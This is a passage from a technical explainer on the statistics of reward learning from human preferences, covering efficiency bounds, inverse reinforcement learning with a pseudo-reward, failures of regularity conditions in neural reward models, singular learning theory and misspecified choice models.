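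3. An estimator for the whole model must also work within this family, so its bound can't be lower. The semiparametric efficiency bound is the highest value that any such family gives, or the limit of these values.

The efficient influence function makes it unnecessary to search through the families. It is a function χ of one observation, with mean zero, such that ψ′(0) = E(χ·s) for every family in the model. It must also be a score that the model allows, or a limit of such scores. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

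ψ′(0)² / E(s²) = E(χ·s)² / E(s²) ≤ E(χ²).

Families whose scores are close to a multiple of χ come as close as desired to equality. The efficiency bound is therefore Var(χ)/n.

The variance of χ replaces the inverse Fisher information. With a single unknown parameter, χ = s/I(θ), and its variance is 1/I(θ). For the reward difference between two responses, χ = (y − p)/(p(1 − p)). Its variance is 4 at p = 0.5, so 400 labels give a minimum standard error of 0.10.

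The error of an efficient estimator is approximately the average of χ over the n observations, so the influence of one observation is about χ/n, which gives the function its name. The bound is a large-sample result. It covers estimators whose error distribution stays stable under small changes in the truth, even if they are not exactly unbiased.

### The log of the behaviour policy as a reward

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, apply this theory to rewards that the analyst never observes. They start by replacing the unknown reward r(s, a) with log b(a|s), which they call a pseudo-reward. The argument has four steps:

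1. Under the pseudo-reward, V = 0 in every state solves the equations. Q is then log b(a|s), and log Σ exp(log b(a|s)) = log 1 = 0.
2. Applying the softmax rule to log b(a|s) returns b(a|s), so the pseudo-reward predicts the observed behaviour exactly.
3. By the result of Cao and colleagues, the pseudo-reward differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. The potential is the true V.
4. Along any trajectory, the shaping terms cancel except for −V at the starting state. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, and differences between policies stay the same.

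The two-state example shows the cancellation. Starting in state 2, compare staying there forever with leaving at once and remaining in state 1.

| Reward function | Value of staying in state 2 | Value of leaving for state 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Altered by the potentials | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Log of the behaviour policy | −1.7 | −11.7 | 10 |

The analyst can find the difference of 10 without knowing which of these reward functions is true. It equals

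10·log b(2→2) − log b(2→1) − 9·log b(1→1),

which depends only on how often the person makes each move. With 1,000 recorded choices in each state, the lowest possible large-sample standard error is 0.45. Almost 80% of the variance comes from state 1. The leaving policy stays there forever, but the person did so only a third of the time.

For a general problem, let π be the policy to evaluate, and let ψ be its value under the pseudo-reward. For trajectories of T steps, van der Laan and colleagues derive the efficient influence function

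χ = V(S₀) − ψ + (1/T)·Σ [w − ρ + w·(log b(A|S) + γV(S′) − Q(S, A))].

V and Q are the ordinary values of π under the pseudo-reward, without shocks. The sum runs over the steps of a trajectory, with state S, action A and next state S′. The ratio ρ is the total discounted frequency with which π visits S, divided by how common S is in the data, and w = ρ·π(A|S)/b(A|S). V(S₀) − ψ reflects variation in starting states, w − ρ uncertainty about the behaviour policy, and the remaining term uncertainty about where actions lead. For a difference between two policies, the analyst subtracts one influence function from the other before taking the variance.

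### Estimators that reach the bound

The analyst can first estimate the behaviour policy with machine learning, take its logarithm and calculate the value of π. Flexible methods smooth the data, and the resulting bias can shrink too slowly for standard errors to be trustworthy. Van der Laan and colleagues remove most of this bias by estimating the terms in χ that follow V(S₀) − ψ and adding their average over the data to the first estimate. They proved that the corrected estimate reaches the efficiency bound in large samples if the error in the estimated log policy shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) and certain products of errors shrink faster than n^(−1/2). The analyst also has to fit the machine-learning models on different data from those used for the correction, which can be done by rotating through parts of the sample.

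The method was tested on simulated choices among four actions, with 300 runs for each sample size. It estimated both the value of a fixed policy and the value an agent would get by adapting its behaviour after losing one of the actions.

| Target | Sample size | Bias before correction | Bias after correction | Typical error before | Typical error after | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
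| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 97.0% |
| Adapted policy | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 0.130 | 0.072 | 90.0% |
| Adapted policy | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 94.3% |

With 10,000 observations, the correction roughly halves the typical (root-mean-square) error, but with 2,500 it barely helps for the fixed policy. The simulations used the correct form of model for the behaviour policy, so they do not show how the method performs when that model is only an approximation.

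Van der Laan and colleagues also reanalyzed 731 episodes of illness among employed men in a 1987 American survey. Every day, each man chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The researchers estimated that if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days, discounted visits would fall by 0.225 per episode (95% interval 0.197 to 0.253), using a discount factor of 0.95. They also estimated the effect of removing the option of sterilization for 2,104 couples. The change in discounted births was close to zero, at −0.004 (interval −0.019 to 0.011), mainly because couples would switch to temporary contraception.

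The estimated value of the policy in the illness study rises by 0.38 when early visits become impossible, but the men would not necessarily be better off. The measure leaves out the shocks, which in this model include the unrecorded reasons for seeing a doctor on a particular day. Suppose someone chooses once between A and B, picking A with probability 90% and B with probability 10%. The average pseudo-reward is −0.33, and removing B raises it to −0.11. With the shocks included, removing B lowers the value from 0 to −0.11, because the person can no longer choose B when it is the better option. Removing an option can never increase the value with shocks included.

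### What fails without the assumptions

The softmax assumption connects choice frequencies to rewards. Demonstrations from one environment can't test it, because Cao and colleagues proved that any behaviour policy that gives every action a positive probability has a reward function that fits it. If a man goes to work out of habit, the method attributes the habit to reward. If the shocks follow another distribution, log-odds no longer equal differences in Q, and the estimated value differences can be wrong however large the sample. Like the Bradley–Terry model, the softmax rule also fixes the unit of reward.

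The analyst must also know the discount factor. In the two-state example, the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the true value difference is 10. An analyst who wrongly assumed a discount factor of 0.5 would calculate a difference of 2.6, whereas evaluating the true rewards at 0.5 would give 2. Policy differences are free of the reward ambiguity only when the analyst evaluates them with the discount factor and transition probabilities that shaped the behaviour.

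Estimates of the reward itself can be even more sensitive to the assumed discount factor. In the illness study, van der Laan and colleagues set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero and estimated the reward for staying home without seeing one. The estimate for the first day of illness was −0.41 with a discount factor of 0, 0.18 with 0.90, 0.46 with 0.95 and 0.86 with 0.99. The men therefore appear to dislike a day at home if the analyst assumes they ignore future rewards, but to like it at the three higher discount factors.

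Finally, people must sometimes take every action in every state. If they never take one, its log probability is minus infinity, and the data can establish only that the action is unattractive. Rare actions make estimates less precise. If the person in the two-state example stayed in state 1 only 1% of the time, the lowest standard error for the value difference would rise from 0.45 to about 2.8 with the same number of choices in each state. The contraception study has a related problem because couples who chose sterilization left the data. Estimates of what they would have done in later years therefore rely on other couples with the same recorded characteristics.

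## Checking the regularity conditions for a neural reward model

The Cramér–Rao bound and its large-sample versions hold only under regularity conditions. A reward linear in a few known features usually meets them. A reward model built on a language model has billions of weights, and most of the conditions fail when a developer trains all of them. The bound can then be infinite for a reward that is easy to learn, or far from the error that a method achieves.

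The table assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the annotators' true choice probabilities, which is a separate condition.

| Condition | All weights trained | Only the last layer trained, features fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth choice probabilities and a fixed set of possible labels | Holds, unless labels are noiseless | Holds, with the same exception |
| One true parameter, inside the allowed region | Fails | Holds if the compared pairs vary in every direction and the true rewards are finite |
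| Invertible information | Fails | Easy to check |
| Far fewer parameters than labels | Fails | Depends on the data set |
| Independent labels from a fixed design | Often fails | Often fails |
| Estimator at the likelihood maximum | Usually fails | Holds if a finite maximum exists and training reaches it |

### Smoothness and uniqueness

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators can give either label as long as the rewards are finite, so the set of possible data doesn't depend on the network's weights. The choice probabilities vary smoothly with the weights if the network's output does. Some networks have kinks in their output, and the output of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word fragment to a few of its many sub-networks, can jump when a small change in the weights alters the routing. The derivatives exist away from these kinks and jumps.

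The weights are not unique, since reordering a layer's hidden units leaves every reward unchanged. This does little harm, because the equivalent weight settings are isolated from each other and the information matrix can still be invertible at each one.

Continuous symmetries are a more serious problem. In LLaMA 7B, each attention head uses one matrix to compress its input to 128 numbers and another to expand the result. Only the product of the two matrices affects the output, so multiplying one by any invertible 128-by-128 matrix and the other by its inverse changes nothing. Each head therefore has 128² = 16,384 parameter directions about which no set of comparisons can provide information, and the model's 1,024 heads together have 16.8 million.

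Other weights are redundant only at certain values. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect. If two hidden units compute the same function, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the reward. The rank of the information matrix can drop at such points, so Rothenberg's theorem cannot show whether the weights are identifiable there.

The true parameter must also lie inside the allowed region. If annotators would always agree about some pair, the true reward difference is infinite, and no finite weights give the right probability.

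### More weights than labels

Let g be the gradient of a pair's reward difference with respect to the model's weights. One label on that pair adds p(1 − p)ggᵀ to the information matrix J, which is the earlier formula for linear rewards with g in place of the feature difference x. Each of these terms has rank one, so n labels give J a rank of at most n. With 100,000 labels and 7 billion weights, the data contain no information along more than 99.99% of the independent directions in weight space.

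The model also has 70,000 weights for every label, whereas the classical theory requires far more labels than weights. Developers can reduce the number of trained weights with low-rank adaptation, which trains only small add-on matrices. But each add-on is a product of two matrices, so it has the same kind of symmetry as an attention head.

### Labels that influence later questions

Labels from the same annotator can be correlated, which makes the usual standard errors too small. Data collection also often involves adaptive queries, as Liu and colleagues note. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied RLHF that keeps collecting new comparisons to refine both the reward and the policy. The pairs in later rounds then depend on the labels in earlier ones.

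The Cramér–Rao bound still holds when earlier answers influence which questions are asked, provided the rule for choosing questions uses only recorded data. Each new score still has mean zero given everything recorded so far, so the information from successive questions still adds up. The total is an average over the designs that the rule might have produced. However, maximum likelihood may not come close to the bound.

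Suppose a developer collects 100 labels on an evenly matched pair. The developer stops if A has won more than half of them and otherwise collects another 300.

1. On average there are 250 labels, so the expected information is 62.5 and the lowest standard error is 0.13.
2. A lucky start for A ends the data collection, while the extra labels dilute an unlucky one. The estimated reward difference is therefore about 0.06 too high on average.
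3. The root-mean-square error of the maximum likelihood estimate is about 0.16, because half the time the estimate rests on only 100 labels.

Collecting more data under the same rule doesn't remove the gap between 0.13 and 0.16, because the amount of information stays random.

### Training that stops before the maximum

A network with more weights than labels can usually fit every label, at least if annotators saw each pair only once and so never contradicted each other. The likelihood then has no maximum at finite weights, which can also happen with linear rewards. Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) note in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* that the weights in logistic regression on such data still converge in direction.

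Suppose 20 annotators all choose A over B. The estimated reward difference then depends on when the developer stops training. If the difference starts at zero and training follows the gradient of the average log-likelihood with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate is about 2.9 after 200 steps, 5.3 after 2,000 and 7.6 after 20,000.

Early stopping also hides uncertainty. In a linear model with nearly even choices, training covers a fraction 1 − exp(−μt) of the distance to the maximum along each direction, where μ is the information per label in that direction and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. After 200 steps, it has covered 99% of the distance where μ = 0.25 but only 5% where μ = 0.0025. Repeated fits from the same starting point will agree closely in the second direction, whatever the true weights are, because they have barely moved. The error there is mostly bias, so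 the analyst needs the Cramér–Rao bound for biased estimators or a simulation of the whole training procedure.

### A reward that depends on a squared weight

A one-weight model shows what can happen where the information vanishes. Let the reward be r = a²x, where x is a known feature. A network with one linear hidden unit computes this reward if the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both equal to a. If two responses' features differ by 1, their rewards differ by d = a².

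1. By the chain rule, the score for a is (y − p)·2a.
2. One label therefore carries information 4a²·p(1 − p) about a. At a = 0 this is zero, and the Cramér–Rao bound for a is infinite.
3. The same label carries information p(1 − p) = 0.25 about d. With n labels, the log-odds of the recorded shares estimate d = a² with a standard error of about 2/√n.
4. Maximum likelihood sets a² to this estimate, or to zero if it is negative. The error in the size of a is the square root of an error of order n^(−1/2), so it is of order n^(−1/4).

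| Labels | Standard error of the log-odds estimate of d | Root-mean-square error of the size of a |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 6,400 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 102,400 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

The infinite bound is correct, but it applies to unbiased estimators of a. Since a and −a give the same labels, any estimator has the same average at both values, so it cannot be unbiased on any interval around zero. The labels still show that a is small, and the reward can be estimated from them at the usual rate.

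The formula is also misleading near the singular point. At a = 0.1 with 400 labels, it gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the error in a. If a is known to be positive, the maximum likelihood estimate has an error of only about 0.16, which is below the bound because the estimate is biased.

Rotnitzky, Cox and colleagues (2000), in *Likelihood-based inference with singular information matrix*, developed the general theory for models with one direction of zero information. If the first nonzero derivative of the log-likelihood has order s, the error in the size of the parameter shrinks as n^(−1/(2s)). Here s = 2. In the earlier example d = θ³, s = 3, so halving the error at θ = 0 takes 64 times as many labels.

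When s is even, the maximum likelihood estimate is exactly equal to the true value about half the time in large samples. So the test of whether the parameter is zero has a different 5% threshold: twice the gain in log-likelihood from fitting the parameter has to exceed 2.71, compared with 3.84 in a regular model.

In the motivating example of Rotnitzky and colleagues, whether people answer may depend on what their answer would have been. If the variance of the answers is known and this dependence is weak, the analyst can estimate its size fairly well but can determine its direction little better than chance. The analyst then knows how much to correct the average but not whether to raise or lower it. If the variance is unknown, the error shrinks only as n^(−1/6), and the estimate becomes extremely sensitive to the assumption that answers are normally distributed.

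### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how well a model predicts instead of how precisely the data determine its weights. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the results. They concern Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. The main result takes four steps:

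1. Let K(θ) be the average log-probability lost per label by predicting with θ instead of the truth. For a single pair with true d = 0, K is about d²/8 for small d. In the squared-weight model it is therefore about a⁴/8.
2. Find the volume of weight settings with K below a small threshold t. Apart from logarithmic factors, it shrinks as t^λ, and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The condition a⁴/8 < t means that |a| < (8t)^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A regular model with k parameters has λ = k/2.
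3. The settings that still fit well after n labels have K of about 1/n or less. Since they make up a share of roughly n^(−λ) of the prior, the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole data set is lower by about λ·log n than if it had known the truth.
4. The expected loss on the next label is the increase in this total from n to n + 1 labels, which is λ·log(n + 1) − λ·log n, or about λ/n.

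With 400 labels and λ = 1/4, the expected loss K is 0.0006. Since K is about d²/8, where d is the reward difference, the error in d is 0.07. If d itself is the parameter, then λ = 1/2 and the same calculation gives an error of 0.10, which is the usual Cramér–Rao figure.

Redundant weights need not increase λ. If r = abx, the model has two weights, but only their product matters, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A language model's λ could therefore be far below half its number of weights. If λ were 3.5 billion, λ/n would be 35,000 for 100,000 labels, although predicting 50–50 every time gives a loss of only log 2 ≈ 0.69 per label. Half the parameter count is therefore useless as a guide here. The formula λ/n is also a large-sample result, so it is informative only when n is much larger than λ.

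The gain from λ = 1/4 applies only when the true reward difference is zero. An even prior on a puts extra weight on values of d = a² near zero, which improves the prediction when the true difference is there. At a = 1, the same model has λ = 1/2. Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that gives no weight to singular points, never has λ below k/2 in a singular model.

This preference for simple solutions can work against the developer. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI alignment. The posterior gives more probability to regions of weights where n times the average loss plus λ·log n is lower. Suppose a simple but wrong reward has λ = 10, the right one has λ = 30, and the wrong one's average loss per label is 0.001 higher. By this formula, the wrong reward is more probable until the data set contains about 250,000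 labels.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution that gradient descent need not find the weights on which the posterior concentrates. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts what gradient descent selects. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls Bayesian learning the best understood method for singular models.

### When labels contain no noise

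Deterministic preferences can also break the theory by allowing estimation error to shrink faster than the usual 1/√n rate. Jourdan and colleagues studied pairs of values drawn from an unknown distribution, each labeled with the value that is more probable under that distribution.

Suppose each label marks the more probable of two values drawn from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. The more probable value is the one closer to θ, so each label shows which side of the pair's midpoint θ is on. With 400 pairs, the nearest midpoints on either side confine θ to an interval about 0.009 wide. The average of the 800 values, without labels, has a standard error of 0.035. With 100 times as many pairs, the interval is 100 times narrower, but the standard error falls only tenfold.

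As θ crosses a midpoint, the probability of a label jumps from 0 to 1, so the log-likelihood isn't smooth and the set of possible data depends on θ. When a label that is certain under one value of θ is impossible under another, the distance measures behind the Chapman–Robbins and Fano bounds are infinite, and the bounds give no useful limit. Jourdan and colleagues instead used the Hellinger distance to prove that no method's worst-case error can shrink faster than 1/n, up to factors that depend on the problem.

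Noisy labels help much less. In the normal example, the two values carry information of 2 about θ, and a Bradley–Terry label adds at most 0.5, so it lowers the standard error by at most 11%.

The fast rate requires annotators who never make mistakes and pairs drawn from the distribution the developer wants to learn. Jourdan and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds of training and comparison might approach the second condition, but they do not claim that their estimator applies directly to realistic language-model training. The rate also takes more data to appear when there are many dimensions. For a normal distribution with k unknown means, the guaranteed error is of order k^1.5/n once n is much larger than k².

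If labels are only nearly deterministic, large reward differences remain hard to measure, as in the single-pair example. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* (2025) points out that earlier online RLHF algorithms need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and that the problem is most severe for questions with objectively correct answers. It proposes an algorithm intended to avoid this growth.

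### Freezing the features

The simplest repair is to treat the network's internal representation as fixed and analyze only the last layer. The methods for linear rewards then apply, and so does the lower bound of 0.40 on the error of the predicted log-odds with 4,096 features and 100,000 labels.

The last-layer bound also holds for the full network if the frozen features are the true ones. An estimator that is unbiased for every reward the network can represent must also be unbiased for those that are linear in these features, so its variance can't be lower than this bound. But the bound may be much too low, because it treats the features as known. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually train the whole network end to end, which adapts the features to the labels.

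An analyst can use half the labels to train the features and the other half to fit the last layer. The features then don't depend on the second half, so the standard errors are valid for the best linear reward in those features. The floor rises to 0.57 because only 50,000 labels remain for the fit.

### Bounding reward differences instead of weights

Another repair is to keep all the weights but estimate the difference in reward between the two items in a pair, instead of the weights themselves. The network's symmetries leave every reward unchanged, so they don't affect this difference. Let g be the gradient of the difference with respect to the weights, J the Fisher information matrix, and J⁺ its pseudoinverse. If JJ⁺g = g, the variance of an unbiased estimate of the difference is at least gᵀJ⁺g.

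*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) interprets the Fisher information for models that also serve as their own reward model. The information in a given parameter direction is the variance of the reward's rate of change in that direction across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. It is therefore zero in directions that only shift the undetermined constant in each prompt's reward.

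In the squared-weight model, this repair works except at the singular point, a = 0. When a is not zero, the gradient of d is 2a, and the formula gives (2a)² / (n·4a²·p(1 − p)) = 1 / (n·p(1 − p)), which is correct. At a = 0, the gradient and the information are both zero, so the formula gives a variance bound of zero and the check JJ⁺g = g still passes. An analyst who evaluates the bound only at a = 0 would wrongly conclude that the reward difference is perfectly known.

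A large network raises a further problem because its weights can far outnumber the labels, so the gradients of all pairs can be linearly independent. If they are, and each pair has one label, the formula gives each compared pair a standard error of at least 2, as if the pairs had nothing in common. The gradient of a new pair usually has a component outside the span of the others, and in that case no finite bound exists.

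With the same 100,000 labels, the floor is therefore 0.40 with frozen features and 2 with all the weights free. Real reward models can do better than 2 because they are biased towards the features the network learned in pretraining. An analyst can account for this bias by putting a prior on the weights and using the van Trees bound. With a normal prior and a linear approximation around the fitted weights, the calculation needs only the matrix of inner products between gradients, which has one row per label instead of one per weight. But the result depends on the prior, and nobody knows which prior best describes a pretrained network.

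Singular learning theory handles exact symmetries and singular points without a linear approximation. However, its value λ/n predicts only the average error of Bayesian prediction with a particular prior. It does not give a lower bound for every method at a given true reward, or the error for a particular pair of responses.

### What recent theorems assume

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, from December 2025, proves that the estimates of a reward model are asymptotically normal. The model includes a second set of weights for how consistently different annotators choose. The theorem assumes:

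- a reward that is linear in a fixed number of known features;
- independent labels, on pairs and annotators that vary in every relevant direction;
- positive effective information about the reward, and only a weak link between the two sets of weights;
- a starting point near the true weights.

From these assumptions, the paper proves that the joint information matrix is invertible and that its training algorithm reaches the same limiting distribution as maximum likelihood. The second result is more substantial because the likelihood is not jointly concave in the two sets of weights. Training must run long enough that n·ρ^T goes to zero, where n is the number of labels, T is the number of iterations and ρ is a constant below 1. With 100,000 labels and ρ = 0.99, it would take about 1,150 iterations just to bring this quantity down to 1. The theorem therefore proves that the estimator is close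 enough to the maximum, but assumes most of the other regularity conditions.

In simulations with three reward weights, two consistency weights and 200 to 600 labels, the 95% confidence intervals covered the true values 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. These results support the theorem where its assumptions hold, but the simulations do not test the case where a network learns its features from the same labels.

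The paper's test of whether two responses have different rewards needs correcting. It adds the variances of the two estimated rewards on the grounds that the responses come from different language models, but both estimates use the same fitted weights, so their errors are correlated. The variance should be calculated from the difference between the feature vectors, as in the earlier calculations. If the two vectors have equal length and a correlation of 0.9, and the weights have equal and independent errors, adding the variances overstates the standard error about threefold.

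*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers rewards that are not linear in the network's weights. Its bound shrinks to zero at a rate of 1/√n as the amount of data n grows, whereas an earlier bound for such rewards did not reach zero even with unlimited data. The result assumes that the network can represent the true reward with weights of limited size, and that the reward and its derivatives are bounded.

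Chen and colleagues' crucial assumption is that α, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ggᵀ over the compared pairs, is positive. They state that the bound is empty if α = 0. By the rank argument, α is zero whenever weights outnumber labels, so a model with 7 billion trainable weights would need at least 7 billion labels. Even then, its continuous symmetries would keep α at zero. Their experiment used a reward network with 84 weights for a simulated running robot and started with 100 labels. The theorem is an advance for small nonlinear models, but it gives no guarantee for a language model trained end to end.

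### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured the Fisher spectrum (the eigenvalues of the information matrix) or the learning coefficient of a reward model, but researchers have measured both on other networks. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) reports the Fisher spectrum of a network that classifies small images, estimated from 1,500 samples at different stages of training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) tracked the learning coefficient of agents in a grid world. It rose in rapid steps as the agents' performance improved, which suggests they were moving to more complex solutions. The paper leaves language models to future work.

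The computation is feasible for large models. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of the loss curvature for language models with up to 100 billion weights. Their method multiplies the curvature matrix by chosen vectors without building the full matrix, and each product takes about as much computation as two gradient calculations. They also found that ignoring the curvature between different blocks of weights, a common shortcut, can produce errors as large as the quantity being approximated.

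When this is applied to a reward model, very small eigenvalues are hard to tell from zero, because rounding errors in the products are of order 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in training. The curvature of the loss also differs from the Fisher information when rewards are nonlinear. In the squared-weight model at a = 0, the Fisher information is zero, but if 210 of 400 labels favor A, the observed information is −20, so the likelihood has a minimum there.

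### A checklist of diagnostics

A developer can test most of the conditions without measuring the whole spectrum:

1. Compare the number of trainable weights with the number of labels. If there are more weights, the information matrix is singular, and a published standard error must rest on frozen features, a prior or some other restriction.
2. Calculate the gradient of the reward difference for about 2,000 compared pairs, multiply each by √(p(1 − p)), and form the matrix of inner products. Its nonzero eigenvalues are those of J for these pairs. If a few eigenvalues dominate, the pairs share a lot of information. If all are of similar size, each label says little about the other pairs.
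3. Evaluate J at several nearby weight settings. A change in rank indicates a singular point, where a small or zero bound may be false.
4. Continue training and watch the reward differences. If they keep growing after the model fits every label, the likelihood probably has no finite maximum, and the size of the rewards depends on the stopping time.
5. Refit the model on separate samples, with a new random starting point for each untrained layer, then repeat with four times as many labels. In a regular model the disagreement between fits should halve. An error of order n^(−1/4) would fall by only 29%, and one of order 1/n by 75%.
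6. Resample whole annotators instead of single labels. If the standard errors rise, the labels are not independent.
7. Ask some annotators the same questions again after a delay. If their answers almost never change and different people agree, the labels may be close to deterministic.
8. Treat the fitted model as the truth, simulate new labels, and repeat the entire procedure, including early stopping and any adaptive choice of questions. Compare the actual errors with the bound, and count how often the confidence intervals contain the simulated truth.

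The simulation tests several conditions at once, but it requires many training runs. A developer who can't do that many can run it on the last layer alone, which checks the sample size and the stopping rule but not the effect of learning the features.

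## Working with a wrong model of human choice

Training a reward model produces rewards even when no reward function can reproduce the annotators' choices. With more labels, these rewards still converge, but to a compromise that depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to compare. The usual standard error measures the distance to that compromise rather than to the true reward.

Any model of human choice will be somewhat wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Analysts therefore need to know what a wrong model estimates and how far that is from the truth.

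### When a reward function can reproduce the choices

In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so log-odds add. Xing gives the general rule for a connected comparison graph whose choice probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1. Some set of rewards reproduces every probability if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, counting a link's log-odds as negative when it is traversed backwards.

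The condition that log-odds sum to zero around every cycle is necessary because reward differences cancel around a cycle. It is sufficient because every path between two items then gives the same total log-odds. The analyst can therefore set one item's reward to zero and find the others by adding log-odds along any path.

A comparison graph without cycles always passes the test. In a data set like HH-RLHF, where each response appears in only one comparison, giving each response its own reward could fit any choice probabilities, so the data cannot test the choice model.

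A fitted reward can also pass the test and be wrong. For example, if annotators favor concise answers more than they would on reflection, as if each one had an extra reward of 1, the log-odds still add up and the fitted reward includes the extra 1.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry model fits a data set if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are statistically independent. A response's reward is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share among winners to its share among losers. A response that makes up 6% of winners and 2% of losers has a reward of log 3, or 1.10.

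If the Bradley–Terry model fits, some data set with independent winners and losers has the same choice probabilities, but the winners and losers in the actual data may be dependent. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence as a warning sign, for example when someone creates the winning response by editing the losing one. A developer can also guarantee a fit by drawing winners from a good source and losers from a bad one. That fit results from how the developer built the data, so it is not evidence that the rewards match what people want.

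### The pseudo-true reward

Let q be the true probability that annotators choose A over B, and p the probability that the model predicts. The average training loss per label on this pair is

−q·log p − (1 − q)·log(1 − p).

This equals a term that depends only on q, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(q, p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. It measures how much log-probability the model loses by predicting p. Averaging over the data set weights each pair by how often annotators compared it. With unlimited labels, training therefore finds the rewards with the smallest weighted average divergence from the true choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for the Bradley–Terry loss and describe the result as a projection of the true probabilities onto the model.

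The rewards at this minimum are called the pseudo-true rewards. If the model is correct, they equal the true rewards, except for whatever the comparisons leave undetermined. Fortunati, Gini and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models*, trace the idea to Peter Huber, who proved in 1967 that maximum likelihood estimates converge even when the model is wrong. Five years later, Hirotugu Akaike identified the limit as the point of smallest divergence.

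Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection on two sets of simulated preferences. The first followed the Bradley–Terry model, and they altered the second to break the model without moving the pseudo-true reward. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to the same target in both cases, but the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second.

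### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

In an example from Xing, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators pay uneven attention to the three pairs. The log-odds that an annotator prefers one option to another equal the difference in their true rewards multiplied by β, the attention paid to that pair. The table uses one of Xing's settings and assumes that annotators compare each pair equally often.

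| Pair | True reward difference | Attention β | Log-odds | Share choosing the better item | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

Every majority favors the better item. But the pseudo-true rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the fitted model ranks B above A.

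The error arises because the fit matches each item's total wins. With 100 labels on each pair, B wins about 128 of its 200 comparisons and A wins about 120. Most of B's wins are against C, where annotators easily notice the difference. The model has no term for attention, so fitting it to these wins gives B a higher reward.

The ranking also depends on the sampling plan. If annotators compare A and B four times as often as each of the other pairs, A's pseudo-true reward is 0.23 higher than B's, although the true rewards and the annotators' behavior have not changed.

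### Precision around the wrong target

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, published in *Econometrica* (1982), White examined how to draw inferences when the model may be wrong. Let H be the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood per label and M the covariance matrix of one label's score. Both are averages over the true distribution of the data, taken at the pseudo-true parameter θ*. Many papers call these matrices A and B. The variance formula follows in four steps:

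1. At the maximum likelihood estimate, the scores sum to zero.
2. Near θ*, the average score falls by H for each unit of θ. The estimate therefore differs from θ* by about H⁻¹ times the average score at θ*.
3. For n independent labels, that average has mean zero and covariance M/n.
4. The covariance of the estimate is therefore about H⁻¹MH⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because M sits between two copies of H⁻¹. When the model is correct, H and M both equal the Fisher information, and the formula reduces to the ordinary Cramér–Rao bound. H and M can differ when the model is wrong, and White found that this makes the standard significance tests invalid.

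The sandwich variance can correct for labels that are not independent. In the earlier example of 100 people who each answered the same question four times, summing each person's scores before calculating M raises the standard error from 0.10 to the correct 0.17.

The sandwich formula does not correct the value the estimate converges to. In Xing's example, with about 400 labels on each pair, the standard error of the estimated difference between A and B is 0.085 by the ordinary formula and 0.086 by the sandwich formula, yet the ranking is wrong.

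The mean squared error shows what is missing. If d is the true reward difference, d* the pseudo-true one and v/n the sandwich variance, then in large samples

mean squared error ≈ (d* − d)² + v/n.

More labels of the same kind reduce only v/n. In the example, d is 1 and d* is −0.12, which gives a permanent gap of 1.12.

| Labels on each pair | Standard error | Typical 95% interval for A minus B | Root-mean-square error |
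|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | −0.46 to 0.21 | 1.14 |
| 400 | 0.086 | −0.29 to 0.05 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | −0.16 to −0.09 | 1.12 |

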